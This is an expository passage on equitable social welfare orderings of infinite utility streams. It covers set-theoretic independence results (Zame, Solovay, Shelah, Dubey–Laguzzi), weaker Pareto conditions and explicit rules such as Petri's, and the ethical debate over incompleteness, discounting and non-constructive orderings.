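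By Zame's Theorem 4, no definable ranking can be proved equitable from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and the Axiom of Choice. The proof uses a second model of Solovay's, in which these axioms hold but every definable set of real numbers is measurable. Equitable orderings exist in this model, by Svensson's proof, but none is definable, because a definable one would yield a definable set that is not measurable. If the axioms proved that some formula defines an equitable ordering, the formula would define one in this model too, so there can be no such proof.

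A definable equitable ordering may still exist. One does exist under Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which is consistent with the usual axioms if they are consistent themselves. Under this axiom, every set appears at some stage of a hierarchy, and each stage adds only sets that formulas define from earlier stages. One can therefore list all sets in a definable order, by the stage at which they first appear and then by the formulas that define them. The list is infinitely long and continues through the ordinals, but every nonempty collection of sets has a first member.

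With such a list, Svensson's extension no longer needs arbitrary choices. We go through all pairs of streams in the order of the list. Whenever the decisions so far leave a pair unranked, we rank the stream that comes earlier in the list above the other and add any rankings that follow by transitivity. A formula can describe this procedure, and the result is an equitable ordering.

The example is compatible with Theorem 4 because the usual axioms do not imply the axiom of constructibility. In Solovay's second model, the list contains only countably many streams, so the same formula does not define a complete ranking of all streams. We can therefore write a formula that may define an equitable ordering, but we cannot prove from the usual axioms that it does.

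### How much choice an equitable ordering needs

Solovay assumed an inaccessible cardinal to build his models. Saharon Shelah proved in 1984 that this assumption is necessary for a model with Dependent Choice in which all sets of real numbers are measurable. Someone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals are consistent could therefore doubt Zame's independence result.

Dubey and Laguzzi removed this dependence by answering a question posed by Mathias and his co-authors. They showed that an equitable ordering also yields a set without the *Baire property*, a topological counterpart of measurability. A set has the Baire property if it differs from an open set only by a *meagre* set, the counterpart of a set of probability zero. A set of streams is open if each member has a finite beginning that guarantees membership. A set is nowhere dense if we can extend every finite beginning to a longer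 one that no stream in the set shares, and a meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets.

Meagre sets and sets of probability zero are both small, but in different senses. The streams of zeros and ones in which half of all utilities are 1 in the long run have probability 1, yet they form a meagre set. This is because we can always extend a finite beginning with enough ones to raise their share well above half.

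For strong Pareto, the proof follows Zame's closely. A set with the Baire property that is unchanged by finite reshufflings is either meagre or has a meagre complement, and this fact replaces the zero–one law. Flipping the first utility then produces the contradiction as before. For intermediate Pareto, Dubey and Laguzzi adapted Lauwers's construction with alternating blocks. They also covered weak Pareto when the utility levels are the positive and negative whole numbers.

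The advantage of the Baire property is that Shelah, in the same 1984 paper, constructed a model with Dependent Choice in which every set of real numbers has it, without assuming an inaccessible cardinal. This model contains no equitable ordering, so if the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms are consistent, they and Dependent Choice do not imply that one exists. Dubey and Laguzzi point out that the model does contain a non-measurable set, so the existence of such a set does not imply the existence of an equitable ordering. They left open whether the model contains a non-Ramsey set.

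Even the existence of all three kinds of irregular set does not guarantee an equitable ordering. The model that contains non-Ramsey sets but no intermediate Paretian, finitely anonymous ordering also contains non-measurable sets and sets without the Baire property. To show that the model has no such ordering, Dubey and Laguzzi consider families of streams whose utilities follow a particular pattern, fixed at some dates and free at infinitely many others. An equitable ordering would yield a set that contains some but not all members of every such family, and the model contains no such set.

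A free ultrafilter is enough to construct an equitable ordering. For the converse, Serafin (2024) shows in *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice* that an ordering satisfying finite anonymity and *strong equity*, in place of a Pareto condition, yields a non-measurable set but need not yield a free ultrafilter. Under strong equity, a stream improves when the gap between two generations narrows from both sides and everyone else's utility stays the same, so (2, 3, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 4, 1, 1, ...).

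Serafin's construction puts two streams in the same class if they differ at only finitely many dates. It starts from Solovay's model and adds a strict ranking of the classes, which does not require adding a free ultrafilter. Streams from different classes rank as their classes do. To compare two streams in the same class, the construction takes a beginning of each long enough to include every date at which they differ and sorts the utilities in each beginning from lowest to highest. The better stream is the one with the higher utility at the first place where the sorted lists differ. In the example above, the sorted lists for the first three generations are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 4), and the first is better because 2 is greater than 1.

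This works because finite anonymity and strong equity only compare streams in the same class. Intermediate Pareto compares streams that differ at infinitely many dates, and Serafin left open whether orderings that satisfy it yield a free ultrafilter. Fatalini and Serafin later proved that a strongly Paretian, finitely anonymous ordering can exist without a free ultrafilter. Since strong Pareto implies intermediate Pareto, orderings that satisfy intermediate Pareto need not yield one.

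Dubey and Laguzzi also asked whether, without the Axiom of Choice, there could be an intermediate Paretian, finitely anonymous ordering of streams of zeros and ones but no strongly Paretian one. This is impossible, because a two-step construction turns any intermediate Paretian ordering into a strongly Paretian one.

The first step replaces the ordering with one that ignores changes at finitely many dates. For each stream u, we collect all streams that are at most as good as some stream that differs from u at only finitely many dates. For any two streams, one of these collections contains the other, so we can rank u at least as high as v when u's collection contains v's. The new ranking still satisfies intermediate Pareto, because gains at finitely many dates never make up for gains at infinitely many.

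The second step codes each stream x as another stream made of blocks. Block n covers n dates, of which the first x₁ + ... + xₙ have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. If x begins (0, 1, 1, ...), the first three blocks are (0), (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). When one generation in x gains, every total from that date on rises by 1, so infinitely many blocks gain a 1 and the coded stream is better. When finitely many generations in x swap utilities, only finitely many totals change, so the coded streams tie. Ranking streams by their codes therefore satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. By Zame's coin-flip theorem, an intermediate Paretian ordering of streams of zeros and ones also yields a non-measurable set.

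## What the theorems mean for ethics with infinitely many people, 2011 to 2026

Completeness, finite anonymity and strong Pareto are each attractive, but nobody can write down an ordering and prove that it satisfies all three. In the 2014 survey, Lauwers concludes that a constructible ranking can satisfy at most two of them, and the same holds if intermediate Pareto replaces strong Pareto. A planner can therefore leave some futures unranked, count fewer gains as improvements, favour some generations over others, or keep all the premises and accept an ordering that nobody can describe. The planner could also give up transitivity, for example by treating every unranked pair as tied, but then a stream could improve without breaking the tie.

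### Incomplete rankings

Lauwers prefers to give up completeness and sees an incomplete ranking as the result of "an unbiased position". Finite anonymity and Pareto leave many pairs of streams undecided, and a planner who starts from a partial ranking does not prejudge those pairs.

The overtaking criterion, which compares running totals, is the standard explicit example. It does not rank the two streams built from the powers of two, because which stream has the larger running total keeps changing.

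In 2007, Basu and Mitra proposed a more cautious rule, under which x is at least as good as y if x has at least as high a total utility up to some date and no later generation is worse off in x. The rule cannot compare (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...) with (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...), because each stream has the lower utility at infinitely many dates. The overtaking criterion ranks the first stream higher because its running total is higher at every date.

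A planner who leaves some pairs unranked still has to take ethical positions on others. Lauwers compares three streams in which every generation eventually has utility 0.5:

- In stream A, the first 3,001 generations have 0.3.
- In stream B, the first 2,000 generations have 0.2.
- In stream C, the first 1,000 generations have 0.1 and the next 1,000 have 0.3.

The totals over the first 3,001 generations are 900.3 for A and 900.5 for both B and C, so Basu and Mitra's rule ties B with C and ranks both above A. A planner who gives priority to the worst-off ranks A first and C last. The Suppes–Sen principle, which uses only finite anonymity and strong Pareto, ranks none of the three pairs.

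The overtaking criterion also depends on the order in which we count people. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, point out that the people within one generation have no natural order. Suppose each generation has two members, A and B. In one future A always has utility 1 and B has 0, and in the other future it is the reverse. If we count A before B, the streams are (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and the criterion favours the first future because its running total is sometimes ahead and never behind. If we count B before A, the criterion favours the other future.

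Comparing the totals only after every second person makes these futures equal. Lauwers describes a general version, which compares totals only at the multiples of some whole number. This rule is explicit and strongly Paretian, but its rankings can change just because time passes. The every-second-person version ties (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and generation 1 has the same utility in both. Once that generation is gone, the rule ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

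The people in an infinite universe may have no natural order. One reader of West's post doubted that life would continue forever, but added that the infinity might be in space, where any starting point for the count is arbitrary. It then seems reasonable to require that the ranking of two streams stay the same when we reorder both in the same way, even if infinitely many people change places. Asheim and colleagues note that Askell calls this the Permutation Principle.

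Under this principle, no ordering can satisfy even intermediate Pareto, with or without the Axiom of Choice. Consider (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). A single reordering turns each into the other, so if one were better than the other, it would also be worse. A complete ranking must therefore tie them. For the same reason it must tie (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...). But intermediate Pareto and transitivity give

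(1, 0, 0, 0, ...) < (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ~ (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) < (0, 1, 1, 1, ...),

where each pattern of four repeats, so the outer two streams cannot tie. For people without a natural order, then, incompleteness is unavoidable unless we weaken Pareto further.

Another reader of West's post objected to applying the principle to generations. Suppose that in one future, 999 of every 1,000 generations have utility 1 and the rest have 0, and that in another future these utilities are swapped. The principle does not allow us to rank the first future higher, but the reader argued that any utilitarian should be able to.

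Asheim and colleagues go further and ignore infinite reorderings even when only one of the two streams is reordered, because a policy can change how many people exist and who they are, so there may be no natural way to match the people in one future with those in another. Their criterion lists people from the worst-off upwards and compares sums of well-being, which may first be transformed to give extra weight to the badly off. It disregards anyone above the *limit inferior*, the lowest level around which the well-being of infinitely many people clusters. In (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) that level is 0, so the one person with utility 1 does not count, and the stream ties with (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). The criterion therefore gives up strong Pareto. It also does not require completeness.

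### Weaker Pareto conditions

A planner who wants a complete, finitely anonymous and explicit ranking has to count fewer gains as improvements. How many fewer depends on the available utility levels.

Dubey (2011) showed in *Fleurbaey-Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order* that an explicit equitable ordering satisfying weak Pareto exists exactly when the set of utility levels contains no copy of the integers, meaning no sequence of levels that continues endlessly both upwards and downwards. Dubey and Mitra gave a rule for such sets, restated in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. When the levels are bounded, the rule takes a weighted average of the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound of a stream's utilities.

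Suppose the levels are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The streams (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) both have a lower bound of 0, but their upper bounds are 1 and 0, so the rule ranks the first higher, as weak Pareto requires. The rule violates weak Pareto for the levels ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ..., because a stream can contain all of them, and moving every generation up one level leaves its bounds at 0 and 1.

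When the utility levels are 0 and 1, the rule ties (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), because it ignores how many generations have each utility. The explicit ranking that Dubey and Laguzzi published in October 2026 avoids this tie. It also counts gains to all but finitely many generations, and it exists for exactly the same sets of levels.

When the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, Dubey and Laguzzi's ranking counts the generations at the lowest level, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are equal and finite, the comparison moves to the next level, and so on. If both counts are infinite at the level being compared, the streams tie. To turn this ranking into numbers, Dubey and Laguzzi list countably many benchmarks, chosen so that one lies between any two streams that do not tie. A stream gets 1/2 if it ranks at least as high as the first benchmark, 1/4 for the second, 1/8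 for the third, and so on, and its number is the sum.

With utility levels 0 and 1, this ranking ties (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) because both have infinitely many zeros. A more general version also counts the generations at or above each level, so it ranks the first stream higher. But it still ties a stream in which 99 of every 100 generations have utility 1 with a stream in which only 1 of every 100 does.

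Other conditions depend on the share of generations that gain. A set of dates has positive *lower density* if its share of the first n dates eventually stays above some positive number. It has positive *upper density* if that share exceeds some positive number infinitely often, even if it comes close to zero in between. It has *density one* if the share approaches 1 as n grows.

In *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti showed that an ordering that counts gains to any set of generations with positive upper density yields a non-Ramsey set, even with two utility levels. Petri (2019), however, found an explicit rule that counts gains to sets with positive lower density when there are finitely many utility levels. It ranks streams by the lower limit of their running averages. The two streams with 99% and 1% of generations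 at utility 1 score 0.99 and 0.01, and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) scores 0.5. The powers-of-two streams tie because the running average of each keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

The blocks that Dubey and colleagues used in the 2020 proof also show why Petri's rule does not cover upper density. The blocks end at dates 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, so the nth block contains a share 1 − 1/n of all dates up to its end. If every second block gains, the share of dates that gain repeatedly rises towards 1 and falls back towards 0. The lower limit of the averages is therefore 0, and the rule gives these gains no weight.

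Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, proved that when utility can take infinitely many levels, no equitable ordering can be explicitly constructed, even if it only has to respect gains by a set of generations with density one. In their coding, the generations at a sparse set of dates have utility 1, and the others have 2, 3, 4 and so on. With the sparse dates 1, 2, 6, 24, ..., the stream is (1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, ...). Removing date 2 from the sparse set gives (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, ...), in which every generation gains except those at the remaining sparse dates, so the generations that gain have density one.

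The table lists the conditions from strongest to weakest, for sets of at least two utility levels. Under each condition, a stream is better if the generations in the first column gain and nobody loses.

| Who gains | Levels that allow an explicit equitable ordering |
|---|---|
| At least one generation (strong Pareto) | None |
| Infinitely many generations (intermediate Pareto) | None |
| A set with positive upper density | None |
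| A set with positive lower density | Any finite set |
| A set with density one | Any finite set |
| All but finitely many generations | Any set without a copy of the integers |
| Every generation (weak Pareto) | Any set without a copy of the integers |

Petri's rule is the most sensitive of the explicit examples to how common good lives are, but no change in finitely many lives affects its rankings. West's post begins with the worry that all forms of altruism would be equally ineffective because we can plausibly affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, and under Petri's rule this worry is justified.

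### Unequal treatment of generations

Discounting keeps completeness and strong Pareto. Koopmans admitted to an ethical preference for treating generations alike, but set it aside because it conflicted with other postulates he found reasonable. In his Nobel lecture he called the resulting loss to distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

Kenneth Arrow gave an ethical argument against equal treatment. Suppose a sacrifice by the first generation would benefit every later one. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite, so the first generation would have to give up almost everything, and Arrow thought it wrong to demand this of anyone. Lauwers replies that the argument assumes later generations are never worse off than earlier ones. If growth turns into decline, discounting may harm people who are already poor.

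Koopmans's postulates also leave the discount rate open, and small differences in the rate matter greatly over long periods. Lauwers reproduces Fleurbaey and Zuber's figures for the return needed to justify investing one dollar today. If the return comes in 200 years, it must be about $16 at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and $206 at 2.7%. If it comes in 1,000 years, it must be about $1.1 million at the lower rate and $372 billion at the higher rate.

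Graciela Chichilnisky proposed adding a term for the long run to the discounted sum. The term in her theorem is non-constructive, but Lauwers points out that the limit inferior can replace it. If both terms have equal weight, the sustainable plan in the forest example then scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, while the plan that destroys the forest scores about 0.30 + 0 = 0.30. The combined rule is explicit and complete, but it still violates finite anonymity because the discounted part favours early generations.

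Dubey and Laguzzi's *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* gives an explicit ordering that favours earlier generations far more. It requires every nonempty set of utility levels to have a lowest member, as the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on do. To compare two streams, we look for the earliest generation that is at the lowest level in only one of them. The other stream is better. If there is no such generation, we repeat the test with the next level, looking for the earliest generation that is at or below that level in only one stream.

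With utility levels 0 and 1, the first generation whose utility differs decides the ranking, so (1, 0, 0, ...) is better than (0, 1, 1, ...). A discounted sum with α = 0.9 ranks the second stream higher, because the discounted gains of all later generations total nine times the first generation's loss.

This extreme priority allows the ordering to satisfy strong Pareto and *Hammond equity*, a weaker form of strong equity under which narrowing the gap between two generations from both sides never makes a stream worse. Lauwers's survey credits Dubey and Mitra, who published their work on the subject in 2014, with a proof that every complete ranking with these two properties is non-constructive, and mentions no restriction on the utility levels. The 2026 ordering is a counterexample for levels such as 0, 1, 2 and so on, so Dubey and Laguzzi revise the earlier claim.

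According to the revision, no function can represent an ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and Hammond equity when there are more than three utility levels, but an explicit ordering may still exist. No explicit ordering exists if the levels contain an infinite descending sequence, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because even weak Pareto and Hammond equity together then yield a non-Ramsey set. When utilities range from 0 to 1, therefore, giving up finite anonymity does not help a planner who wants to keep Hammond equity.

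### Orderings that nobody can describe

A planner who wants a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto has to rely on an ordering like the one Svensson proved to exist. Lauwers thinks such orderings have no place in the debate, because how to evaluate policies for the distant future is a normative question and only well-defined, constructible criteria can help answer it. On this view, Svensson's proof "contributes almost nothing" to the discussion of how to rank streams. Zame also concluded that equal regard for all generations is hard to put into practice, and Dubey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that policy makers cannot use Svensson's ordering.

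These objections concern the use of an ordering, and an ordering might be correct even if nobody can use it. Svensson's proof shows that, if standard mathematics is consistent, one can hold without contradiction that generations count equally, that every gain matters and that any two futures are comparable.

There are many equitable orderings, and they disagree about the pairs that the Suppes–Sen principle leaves unranked. Anyone who believes that one of them is correct needs a further reason to say which one.

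A defender of completeness can also answer that planners need only some comparisons. Ramsey found the best rate of saving without a way to rank every pair of streams. Asheim and colleagues apply their criterion, which need not be complete, to a model of Ramsey's problem and obtain an efficient and sustainable path.

But this answer supports incomplete rankings just as well. All equitable orderings agree on exactly the strict rankings and ties given by the Suppes–Sen principle, which is explicit. A planner who cannot identify the correct ordering can rely only on these comparisons and on any others that further ethical premises justify. Lauwers describes how such premises add comparisons. Requiring that rankings not depend on where each generation's utility scale has its zero leads to Basu and Mitra's rule, and requiring Hammond equity leads to a rule that gives priority to the worst-off.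 Neither rule ranks the powers-of-two streams. Someone who believes in a complete ordering will think that one of these streams is better or that they are equally good, but has no more guidance in choosing between them than someone who considers them incomparable.
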